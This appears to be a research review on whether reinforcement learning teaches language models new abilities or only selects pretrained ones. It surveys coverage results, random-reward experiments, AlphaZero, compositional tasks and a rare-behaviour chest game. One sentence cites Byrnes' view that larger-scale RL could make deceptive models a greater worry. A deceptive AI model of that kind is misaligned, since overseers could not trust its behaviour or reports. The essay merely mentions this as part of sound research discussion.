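Selecting among a base model's behaviours need not make any correct answer less likely. Wu and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which a model must reach a certain success rate on a question while staying as close as possible to the base model in KL divergence. The best policy has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty. It makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor, so pass@k cannot fall for any k.

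The same calculation shows why the nearest solution relies on familiar answers. Suppose a base model gives correct proofs a total probability of 0.1%, and the target is 30%. Multiplying the probability of every correct proof by 300 moves the model about 2.1 bits (the KL divergence with logarithms in base 2). Reaching 30% through one unusual proof that started with a probability of one in a million would move it about 5.1 bits. A learner that reaches the target while staying as close as possible to its base model will therefore spread the increase over the proofs it already tends to write.

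Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) call RL's tendency to settle on solutions near its starting point "RL's Razor". A KL penalty is one reason, but Yue and colleagues saw the same limits in runs without one. Another is that the model trains only on its own answers, whereas imitation can teach it answers it would never have written.

If ideal selection never reduces coverage, the losses in the table must have another cause. A likely one is that a network cannot adjust its answers to each question separately. When RL strengthens a method that works on most problems, it may weaken another that works on only a few. The model then goes from rarely solving those few problems to never solving them, even though training never punished a correct answer to them.

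### Tracing the choice to the training data

Alibaba has not published Qwen's pretraining data, so outside researchers cannot check which behaviours came from it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on public data. The data included three collections of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognisable style. The solutions in TinyGSM are short computer programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 are programs in another style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary English.

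They then trained the models with RL on school mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. During its first pass through the training problems, the smaller model that had seen all three collections switched to writing nearly everything in the style of TinyGSM, and most of its gain in accuracy came at the same time. Its pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. A stronger KL penalty preserved some English solutions and kept pass@64 steady, but Yue and colleagues found that adding a penalty to their own runs lowered pass@128.

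A style's initial frequency and accuracy did not fully determine whether it became dominant during RL. In one run, the TinyGSM style became dominant even though only 28% of the model's first answers used it, while 62% used the OpenMathInstruct1 style. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began RL with a similar mix of styles, and its TinyGSM-style answers were still more accurate. Yet the OpenMathInstruct1 style became dominant, and the finished model was worse. If the two styles were fixed actions with fixed rewards, the one with the higher reward would always become more common. The pretraining data must therefore also have affected how readily each style improved or spread during RL.

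Model size also affected the outcome. With the same three collections, the 1-billion-parameter model came to favour English solutions, although they were the rarest style at the start and TinyGSM answers were more accurate. It also ended up more accurate than the smaller model.

These experiments give the clearest link between a behaviour after RL and its source in pretraining, but they trace a style of writing rather than an ability. The larger models also improved on harder problems that were absent from their RL training. One rose from 33.4% to 43.8% on a set of competition problems after RL on school exercises alone. Another rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. Its pretraining included only the TinyGSM collection of solved problems, so switching between the three styles cannot explain its gain. Zhao and colleagues point out that the models with the largest gains had been pretrained on similar competition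 problems. This is compatible with selection, but their data cannot show whether RL selected a better method or improved the models' arithmetic.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for reasoning habits a model needs before RL can improve it. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about 3 billion parameters, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 steps of the same RL training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

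Before RL, Qwen already checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues proposed that RL had improved Qwen more because Qwen already had these habits for RL to amplify. To test this, they first trained Llama to imitate a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed the habits, then ran RL again. After this, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

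Llama did equally well when all the sample solutions reached wrong answers, so it had not simply learned the answers from them. When the samples contained only filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so the benefit did not come just from writing more. RL also strengthened checking and backtracking, while the other two habits faded.

These results came from one game, so they repeated the test with general mathematical text. They selected web pages rich in the four habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After RL, Llama matched Qwen. A control set, rewritten by the same model from pages with few of these habits, brought little improvement, so the rewriter's style alone cannot explain Llama's gain.

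Gandhi and colleagues call the habits necessary, but their experiments show only that adding them was enough to help this Llama model at this game. The experiments don't rule out that a longer run, or one with a reward for partial progress, could have produced the habits from a lower starting point. What a model can gain from RL may depend heavily on its prior, but the experiments also suggest that developers can add a missing habit to that prior with a little imitation training just before RL begins.

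### Rewards that carry no information

If a base model already has a good method, even training that ignores whether its answers are right might lead it to use that method more often. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported this effect in Qwen models. According to Clay and colleagues' summary, the models improved at mathematics with random rewards, and even with rewards that tended to favour wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialised for mathematics, also began to reason in code more often. Other model families did not benefit consistently. Some readers took the result to suggest that many successes of RL on Qwen models might have little to do with the reward.

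Under the exact learning rule, a random reward should not change the model, because every answer gets the same reward on average and so has an advantage of zero. Any change must come from chance in the sampling or from details of the training algorithm.

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment, rewarding each answer with a random number between 0 and 1, and varied the prompts. Trained on 100 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math improved on two mathematics tests, as in the original study. Trained on 10,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, it barely improved on one test and got worse on the other. Its choice of words also became much more random with the conversation prompts, but not with the mathematics problems.

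They then tried OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI that had not shown Qwen's gains from random rewards. When an instruction-tuned OLMo was trained on 10,000 mixed prompts, its performance declined broadly after about 400 steps, with sharp falls in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. When it was trained on 100 mathematics problems, the damage was mostly confined to mathematics. Accuracy on school exercises fell from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge slipped from about 65% to 62% and instruction-following from about 79% to 77%.

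Clay and colleagues attribute both results to the base model's habits. They argue that repeated training on a few prompts makes a model more certain of the answers it already tends to give, which helps if those answers are right and hurts if they are wrong. On a broad set of prompts, random rewards encourage every kind of answer and gradually erase what the model has learned.

This fits Qwen better than OLMo. OLMo gets 86% of school exercises right, so it already tends towards correct answers, and greater certainty alone should not have lowered its score by 54 points. The two sets of prompts differ in breadth, subject and how often each prompt recurs, so the experiment cannot show which difference matters most.

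The random-reward results still give the selection view some support, because a random number contains no information about mathematics, so Qwen's improvement must have drawn on something the model already had. A gain from RL on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the reward taught the model anything, unless the researchers also tried a random reward or another family of models. But the results do not show that an accurate reward works in the same way, since accurate rewards also improve models that random rewards damage or leave unchanged.

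### Counting the bits

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025), who studies how the brain's learning algorithms bear on AI safety, tries to quantify how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining. Byrnes imagines a prompt that asks for a difficult proof and guesses how likely the model is to answer correctly at each stage of training. A gain in probability can be measured in bits, where one bit is a doubling.

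| Stage | Probability of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| After RL from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After RL with verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. Byrnes concludes that the later stages mostly favour some pretrained patterns over others and do not develop new ones from scratch. Byrnes calls the probabilities a guess and is unsure how far to trust the measurements by Yue and colleagues that bear on the last step.

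Even if the guesses are right, the percentage depends heavily on the starting point. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 10⁻⁵⁰ is the chance of producing a particular sequence of ten tokens at random. For a particular proof of 1,000 tokens, the chance would be 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. Pretraining would then supply about 16,600 bits, or 99.95% of the total, although RL's contribution would be unchanged. Most of these bits rule out gibberish, and a model would gain nearly all of them by learning to write fluent mathematical English, whether or not its proofs were correct.

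The last few bits determine whether the model is useful. At a 0.1% success rate, a mathematician would have to check about a thousand proofs to find a correct one. At 30%, three or four would usually be enough. Counting bits also understates the value of reliability. Raising the success rate from 30% to 99.9% adds only 1.7 bits, but for a job of twenty such steps, it raises the chance of finishing without an error from about one in 29 billion to 98%. Measured over the whole job, the same improvement is 35 bits. The share credited to RL therefore depends on the size of the task, even if the training is the same.

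Byrnes also argues that RL involves relatively little training. RL from human feedback uses much less computation than pretraining, and RL with verifiable rewards spends most of its computation generating attempts and makes relatively few updates to the model. This makes it plausible that RL leaves most of a model's knowledge unchanged. But few updates can still have large effects. The 8.3 million tokens that Gandhi and colleagues used were a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining, yet they determined whether RL on Llama would stall.

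In this form, the selection view describes a balance between pretraining and RL that developers can change. Byrnes thinks the rule of thumb might fail if RL with verifiable rewards grows enough, and that people should then worry more about deceptive models. Most experiments supporting the view used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and far less RL than developers now use for their leading models.

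## The case that reward builds behaviours pretraining did not supply

If RL could only select among behaviours found in human text, it could never take a model far beyond what people already know. Silver and Sutton point out that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs are missing from human data, so an agent has to find them through its own attempts. Imitation also passes on mistakes. An agent trained to imitate experts 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits, and people replaced such ideas only by testing predictions against the world.

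This shows that discovery takes more than imitation, but a new theorem might still be an unusual arrangement of familiar steps. Supporters of this view turn to board games for a case where the learner had no human examples to select from.

### A player that began with random moves

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). A separate network learned each game from random parameters, without seeing any human games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. It later played Stockfish 100 times and lost no games. During training, it began playing the twelve most common human openings. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*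 (2021) reports that many human chess concepts could be read from the trained network.

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces a probability p(a) for each move a, along with an estimate v of the game's result. Before each move in training, the program simulates 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried. How often the search visited each move gives a second set of probabilities, π(a), which is usually better than the network's own. The program picks its move from π. When the game ends with a result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to reduce

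(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term improves the network's forecast of the result, and the second moves its choices towards those of the search. The next search then starts from a better network.

A program that starts with random moves can learn through self-play because it gets useful rewards from the start. Every game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random. Chess and shogi allow draws, but enough games had a winner for the same method to work. A language model with random parameters would practically never write a correct proof, so it would get almost no reward to learn from. AlphaZero's opponent also improved at the same rate as AlphaZero, so the games never became too easy or hopelessly hard. Because the exact rules were built into the program, it could play 44 million games of chess against itself without anyone having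 to judge them.

Silver and colleagues describe this as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018) objects in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that the developers built in a great deal, including the rules, the tree search and a network whose layers suit patterns that recur across a board. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had less built in. It received the pixels, the score and the joystick moves, but no rules or search.

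As Marcus says, AlphaZero had a strong prior. This prior was in its design and inductive bias, and its starting policy contained no chess skill. AlphaZero therefore shows that reward, with search, can build superhuman behaviour that no earlier training supplied. It doesn't show that the same would happen in language, where random attempts rarely earn any reward.

Silver and Sutton's example from mathematics is closer to language models. AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of its proofs were therefore its own, but we can't tell from these numbers how many contained an idea absent from the human proofs.

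Repeated selection can also produce behaviour that the original model would almost never show. Suppose each stage of training takes something the current model does once in a thousand attempts and makes it routine, and that each new behaviour builds on the last. After five stages, the model would routinely do something that the original model might have done once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Each stage would look like selection, but no one could have found the final behaviour by sampling from the original model.

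### Long training and problems the base model never solved

ProRL is the best-known attempt to get a similar effect in a language model. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL for an unusually long time. They used a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a newer version. They reported that the trained model always succeeded on some tasks where the base model failed however many attempts it had.

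Wu and colleagues, who found that ProRL lost more questions than it gained overall, also tested it on puzzles its developers had singled out as hard for the base model. On nine kinds of puzzle, the base model caught up with ProRL when given enough attempts. On three others, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. These were transforming rows of digits, colouring the points of a larger network, and boxnet, which requires answers in a strict data format. On the other three, the base model overtook ProRL. In a puzzle about counting legs, for example, ProRL solved 28% of questions on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model had solved 40% and ProRL 30%.

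The three lasting gains may have different causes. Wu and colleagues suggest that RL taught the model to combine steps it could already do some of the time, or to write answers in a form the checker accepts. Few people would call better formatting a new way of reasoning, though it is useful.

Results on a set of olympiad problems provide some evidence of a deeper change. Wu and colleagues took solutions written by two other models and measured the probability that ProRL and its base model assigned to each token. RL had made the solutions more probable on problems that only ProRL had solved, and less probable on problems that only the base model had solved. So the newly solved problems were probably not just lucky samples, although there were few of them.

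Defenders of the selection view can also reply that no finite number of failures shows a behaviour to be impossible. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so every possible answer has one too. After 8,192 failures in a row, we can be 95% confident only that a model's success rate is below about 0.04%. Wu and colleagues also followed the common practice of excluding the least likely tokens at each step, which could hide correct answers that the base model would occasionally write.

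More training does not reliably produce more gains. Wu and colleagues followed another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of RL with a different recipe. By step 30, it had gained 13 olympiad problems and lost 22. By step 300, the gains had fallen to 5 and the losses had risen to 61. If long training did extend ProRL's abilities, the recipe or the tasks must have mattered too.

### Combining skills the model already has

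Some of the strongest evidence comes from invented tasks, where researchers know exactly what the model has learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made up functions that transform strings of characters. A model learned individual functions by ordinary next-token training, then practised combinations of them with RL. It could then solve combinations it had never seen, including chains of three or more functions, which were longer than any it had practised. The skill also carried over to a different task once the model knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

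For RL to teach a model to combine skills, the practice problems have to require combining them. In a blog post on the same work, Yuan and colleagues explain that RL on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same for mathematics. After RL, models often scored above 69% on separate skills but almost always failed when a problem needed both. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

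*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares two ways of training a small Llama model. The model scored 37% on the paper's zero-shot test when it first learned the separate skills and then practised combining them with RL, and 10% when it imitated solutions to combined problems.

Pretraining did supply all the parts, as a supporter of selection can answer, but that leaves open whether it must also supply some ability to combine them. Qu (2026) tested this in *Primitives and Paths* with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. In that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught both operations to three small models, gave some of them 100 worked examples of combinations, and then trained all three with the same RL.

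| Model | Worked combinations before RL | Solved on one attempt, before → after RL | Solved within 64 attempts, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 5% → 31% | 7% → 32% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 55% → 98% | 63% → 99% |

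All the models could perform each operation almost perfectly. Without worked examples of combining the operations, the two Qwen models learned nothing from RL, while Gemma went from solving none of the test problems to solving about half. Qu found in the training records that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few chance successes were apparently enough for RL to start working.

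*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar limit with chains of algebra problems. After a model had imitated solutions to two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model knew the separate steps. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The models may have differed in how often they combined skills by accident before RL began.

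It is also hard to measure whether a model already has the parts. Qu gave some models 300 worked combinations but never taught them the adding operation separately. They failed almost every time when tested on that operation alone, yet RL raised their success on full problems to between 17% and 40%, so they could use the operation only inside a longer solution.

### Sharpening and discovery

In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that RL can do both things, depending on how developers set it up. Sharpening is their term for selection that makes a model's output less varied. They expect it when the model has little room to think, the training problems are narrow and the reward only marks a final answer right or wrong. (They found that dense rewards helped.)

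In discovery, the model learns to chain skills into a longer procedure, such as proposing a solution, checking it, noticing an error and trying again. This works best when the model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Longer chains then succeed more often, so reward reinforces them, and the model may eventually write chains much longer than its base model ever would.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of tries and always notices when it is wrong, but then tries again only 10% of the time. It will succeed on about 22% of problems. If RL raises the chance of trying again to 95%, it will succeed on about 83%. To reach a tenth try, the model must choose to try again after each of nine failures. Given nine failures, the original model would do this about once in a billion times, and the trained model would do it about 63% of the time.

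Judged as a whole answer, the ten-try solution is new. But sampling the original model ten separate times and using its own checks to pick an answer could give much the same benefit. Chaining the tries adds more than this only when later tries use information from earlier failures.

### RL before imitation

Many models that researchers use to study RL have already been trained to imitate worked solutions, which may leave less for RL to find. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, therefore pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to copies saved during pretraining.

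One copy had been trained on only 4 billion tokens before RL. RL raised its single-attempt score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%, and its pass@32 also rose substantially. When a copy was first trained to imitate one worked solution per problem, that training raised pass@32. The RL that followed lowered pass@32 slightly but still improved the single-attempt score. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing other researchers have seen comes from the imitation stage and not from RL itself.

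The comparison shows that RL's effect depends on what comes before it, but the conclusion goes too far. Yue and colleagues had seen narrowing in models that went straight from pretraining to RL, and it usually appeared only after tens or hundreds of attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, where making existing solutions more likely can look like adding new ones. If RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%, its chance of solving the problem at least once in 32 attempts rises from 3% to 81%, although the base model would probably have solved it within a few thousand attempts.

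RL on the earliest copies was also unreliable. Some runs failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude them. RL helped less on harder competition-style problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gains from RL much more than making the model four times larger did. Imitation alone beat direct RL at pass@8 and pass@32 when the model had about 23 varied solutions per problem to imitate instead of one. RL could therefore widen the range of problems this model solved, but how much depended heavily on the model's prior.

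### What would count as new

Qu argues that whether RL creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do, so the question has no general answer. The answer also depends on what "new" means, and under some definitions the two sides have nothing to disagree about.

If a behaviour counts as new only when it had zero probability before training, RL never creates any, because every answer starts with some probability. Even a network with random parameters has some chance of outputting a proof. Pretraining creates nothing new under this definition either, so the definition cannot support the claim that pretraining supplies abilities and RL does not. If any new arrangement of familiar steps counts, RL creates new behaviour all the time, and so does almost any other training.

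A more useful definition counts a behaviour as new if the base model would not produce it within, say, 10,000 attempts under stated test conditions, and the trained model produces it reliably. Researchers can measure this, but the answer depends on the length of the problem. Suppose a base model gets each step of a problem right 20% of the time and RL raises this to 95%. On two-step problems, the base model succeeds on 4% of attempts, so RL appears to have selected something it could already do. On eight-step problems, the base model succeeds about once in 390,000 attempts and the trained model succeeds 66% of the time, so the same improvement appears to have created a new ability.

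The two sides make different predictions about how such differences grow. If RL only makes particular answers more frequent, its advantage should shrink as the base model gets more attempts, and should not extend to problems longer than those in training. If RL teaches a general way of combining steps, the base model should need many more attempts to keep up as problems get longer, with the number rising steeply. Yuan and colleagues' result on longer chains fits the second prediction, though only for simple invented functions.

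Another test compares RL with plain selection, in which researchers draw many answers from a model, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. If selection explains all of RL's gains, it should work about as well as RL. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* made this comparison with a model pretrained on a known set of symbol-rewriting steps. Training on correct answers helped early and then levelled off. The model trained with RL, which was rewarded only for its final answer, went on to solve unseen problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

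The results for Qu's Gemma model could support either side. The model failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems before RL and solved about half the problems afterwards, so the ability was new by any practical standard. But its training began with a few accidental successes on other problems of the same kind, and the two Qwen models that had no such successes learned nothing.

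## When reinforcement learning finds a rare behaviour

The contrast between Qu's Gemma and Qwen models suggests a threshold, but Qu did not control how rare the first successes were. To locate one, researchers have to set the prior themselves and run RL from it many times. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did this by writing every game their models learned from.

### A chest game with a known best move

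In the full version of the puzzle, one to three obstacles block the exit from a room. Two tools lie beside each obstacle, and the learner earns a reward of 1 if it gets out within a step limit and 0 otherwise. In a normal world, the familiar tool works 80% of the time and the other one does nothing. In a changed world, only the other one works. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so when the familiar tool fails once, the learner can't tell whether it was unlucky or the world has changed.

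It can work out the odds, though. If 5% of locks are broken, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this one is broken after the key has failed k times:

b(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k),

where 0.2 is the chance that the key fails in a working lock. The result is 5% before any failure, 21% after one, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one attempt left, the hammer succeeds with probability b and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − b), so the hammer is the better choice once b passes about 44%. An ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

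A scripted player that knew these odds generated 9 million games. After k failures, it hedged by switching with probability b(k). Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained networks of 10.7 million parameters from scratch on the games, and the networks copied the hedging closely. They assigned the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two.

RL moved these models towards the better choice after both one failure and two. After one failure, when the key is still the better bet, the hammer's share fell from 22% to 10%. After two, when the hammer is better, its share rose from 56% to 77%. This rise came even though the key opens most chests and so appears in most of the rewarded attempts, which might have made the models more likely to persist with it.

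These models had often seen the right switch. To make it rare, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games by a second scripted player, who kept using the key until it had failed four times, when switching was too late to help in the RL problems. By changing the mix, they could vary how often the switch after two failures appeared, from one in 23 decisions to one in 23,000. The rules, tools and reward stayed the same.

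### Nine rules or none

Each standard RL run consisted of 102,400 attempts at nine kinds of obstacle, each with its own familiar tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch at none of the nine, 53 learned it at all nine, and the other 19 learned it at some. When the switch was most common in the games, 21 of 30 runs learned it for more than half of the obstacles. When it appeared in at most one in 232 decisions, none of 90 runs did. Between these extremes, the outcome seemed to depend on luck, and the same base model could succeed with one group size and fail with another.

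The pattern suggests that the model in a successful run learned a general rule of trying the other tool when the familiar one fails. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool at one of the nine obstacles, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Reward had strengthened switching at other obstacles, and the network's inductive bias extended it to this one. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not look inside the networks, but they suggest that all the obstacles share one mechanism, so success at any one strengthens switching at the rest. Theory also offers some support for sudden take-off. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that a model moving on to longer problems can stay near zero reward for a long time and then improve rapidly.

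In runs where the rare switch was far from becoming common, RL reduced its probability by between a quarter and a half from the base model's level. This seems to conflict with the earlier two-action calculation, in which the better action always gains probability. After two failures, the hammer succeeds 57% of the time and the key only 35%, so a learner that treated this decision separately should slowly have come to prefer the hammer.

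But the network uses the same parameters for all its decisions. In half of the training problems, the last chance to open the chest came after at most one failure, when the key is the better choice. RL therefore produced many rewarded attempts with the key and almost none with the hammer, and the habit of using the key probably spread to the one decision where it was wrong.

A much larger model shows signs of the same effect. *F-GRPO* (2026) tracked a fixed set of correct answers that Qwen2.5-7B had rarely given before RL. Training with groups of eight made these answers less likely, and it did so more than training with groups of 2 or 32. A plausible reason is that a group of eight is large enough to reinforce the common answers but usually too small to include a rare one.

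### Counting successful groups

One number, which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated from the base model before training, predicted which runs would take off. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches to the hammer in time and wins. If one attempt at problem i has probability qᵢ of doing this, and the run presents each problem r times to groups of N attempts, the count is

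D = Σ r × [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N],

which adds up the group arithmetic from earlier over a whole run. Ordinary sampling would almost never catch an action with a probability of one in 100,000, so they read the probability of switching directly from the network at each decision.

Across 400 runs, the rare behaviour became common in about one in ten when D was 10, half when D was 35 and nine in ten when D was 80.

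Large groups did worse on the same number of attempts because there were fewer of them. A run of 102,400 attempts makes 25,600 groups of 4 or 400 groups of 256. Only 5% of the chests have broken locks, so the hammer can win in about 1,280 of the small groups but about 20 of the large ones, however often the model tries it. A second win in the same group adds little, since the first already makes that group reinforce the hammer. When the switch was most common, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

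Further tests changed how a run used its problems and its budget. Each pair of rows in this table differs in one respect.

| Run | Took off |
|---|---|
| 400 problems in groups of 256, each seen once | 1 of 10 |
| The same 400 problems, each seen eight times | 10 of 10 |
| Groups of 4, every problem new | 6 of 10 |
| As many groups of 4, each problem seen 32 times | 10 of 10 |
| One uninterrupted run | 9 of 10 |
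| The same budget split into eight restarts from the base model | 3 of 10 |

The second run in the table used eight times as many attempts as the first, so its success is partly due to the extra attempts. The next two runs used the same number of groups, and repetition still helped. A model gets better at a problem with practice, so its later attempts succeed more often than the base model's would. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown about sixfold on problems the run had seen eight times. It had also grown 2.5-fold on unseen problems, so the model was not just memorising. Without repeats, the chance had fallen to 0.7 times its starting value.

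Restarting discards this partial progress. A run that has not taken off has usually done little lasting damage. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues continued such runs, 21 of 30 took off.

The budget tests matter most for the dispute about selection. When the switch occurred in one decision in 232, no run learned it on the original budget, and someone who stopped there might have concluded that RL could not teach it. With four to eight times the budget, the count predicted that 15.1 of 20 runs would take off, and 15 did. For a switch ten times rarer, the count predicts that a run has even odds of taking off at about 40 times the original budget.

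The figure of 35 depends on the training setup. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimiser raised it two- to threefold, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, the largest size tested. A formula fitted to some training recipes failed to predict results for recipes outside their range, including other model sizes. The world is artificial, with a vocabulary of 108 tokens and one kind of decision to learn. OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary language model, won only 60% of games in the normal world, mostly because it gave invalid replies, so RL could not be run on it.

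### One quotation and one equation

Clay and colleagues worked with ordinary language models and much simpler targets. In one experiment, a model had to produce a particular film quotation about a box of chocolates, and in the other, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to solve one problem from the 2025 AIME. They ran RL with a sparse reward and again with a dense one. For the quotation, the dense reward depended on how many single-character changes would turn the model's answer into the target.

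| Model and target | Before RL | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

For the quotation, the results follow the same order as the starting probabilities. Copies of the four models that were first trained on the quotation began at 8% to 43%, and all ended above 92% with the sparse reward. With the dense reward, one model that had started low learned the quotation and another improved slightly, but Qwen3-8B did not improve.

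The AIME problem is to count the pairs of integers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factorises into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both sets contain (0, 0), so the answer is 117, rather than the 118 you get by counting that pair twice.

Clay and colleagues built the dense reward around this solution. A language model with 32 billion parameters checked each attempt for five steps, from setting up the algebra to subtracting the overlap. The steps added 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 to the reward, with larger amounts for later steps so that the learner had less incentive to stop early. An answer of 118 received 0.6 and the correct answer received 1. Going round in circles without reaching the answer reduced the reward by 0.3.

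They conclude that the supposed limits of RL come from sparse rewards. This claim is too strong for the sparse-reward result on the AIME problem. At a success rate of 3.92%, more than a quarter of groups of eight would contain a correct answer, so the model should have had something to learn from. On the quotation, Qwen2-7B's success rate started lower and stayed flat for about 40 steps before rising sharply. The AIME run may have been too short, or the problem may have been harder to learn for some other reason. Results from a single problem can't show which explanation is right.

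The dense reward also contained a lot of information, because someone had already solved the problem, listed the steps and identified the most likely mistake. Clay and colleagues found that the trained model had combined partial steps into valid solutions unlike their reference solution, so it was not only copying. This is good evidence that RL can build a solution when the reward can give credit for its parts, but a developer who wants a model to prove an open conjecture has no such list of steps.

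They also trained a copy of the model to avoid the correct answer. It began at 0% and stayed there with both rewards. With the dense reward, however, its average score rose to about 0.6, the score an attempt earns for completing all five steps or for answering 118. The model seems to have relearned most of the working without ever writing 117. A very low probability on one short part of a solution can therefore keep a model from producing the whole solution, even when it has learned the rest from reward.

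Outside such extreme cases, a model may still solve a problem later in a run after failing every earlier attempt. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) studied 696 problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was failing at one point in training. When RL continued from that point, the model went on to solve about 15% of them, on average over five continuations. Some of these successes were probably lucky samples, but practice on other problems can also raise the chance of a first success, as it did in the chest game.

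### Forecasts for larger systems

A developer training a large model usually can't calculate the successful-group count, because nobody knows in advance which behaviour will matter. So researchers have looked for simpler measurements of the base model that predict the outcome of RL.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues used chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them to imitate written analyses of positions, and then ran RL on puzzles. The reward was 1 if the model found every move of a solution and 0 otherwise.

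The models that predicted human moves best in pretraining also solved the most puzzles after RL. At the largest amount of RL computation, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and the final single-attempt score was 0.99 in size, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. Shen and colleagues summarise both effects in one formula:

score = f(L) + g(n, T) × log₁₀(C / C₀),

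where L is the pretraining loss, n the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the computation spent on RL and C₀ a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in RL adds the same number of points, g, and g grows mainly with T. The formula applies only while scores are well below their ceiling. They found a similar pattern in mathematics, with 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model that had read between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

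This need not conflict with the coverage theorems, under which the model with the best pretraining loss may not be the best one for RL. The models in each comparison learned from the same kind of data, where loss and coverage probably improve together. The score is also an average over many puzzles, which can rise smoothly even if the model learns each underlying skill suddenly. A forecast of the average is therefore little help in predicting whether a particular rare behaviour will appear.

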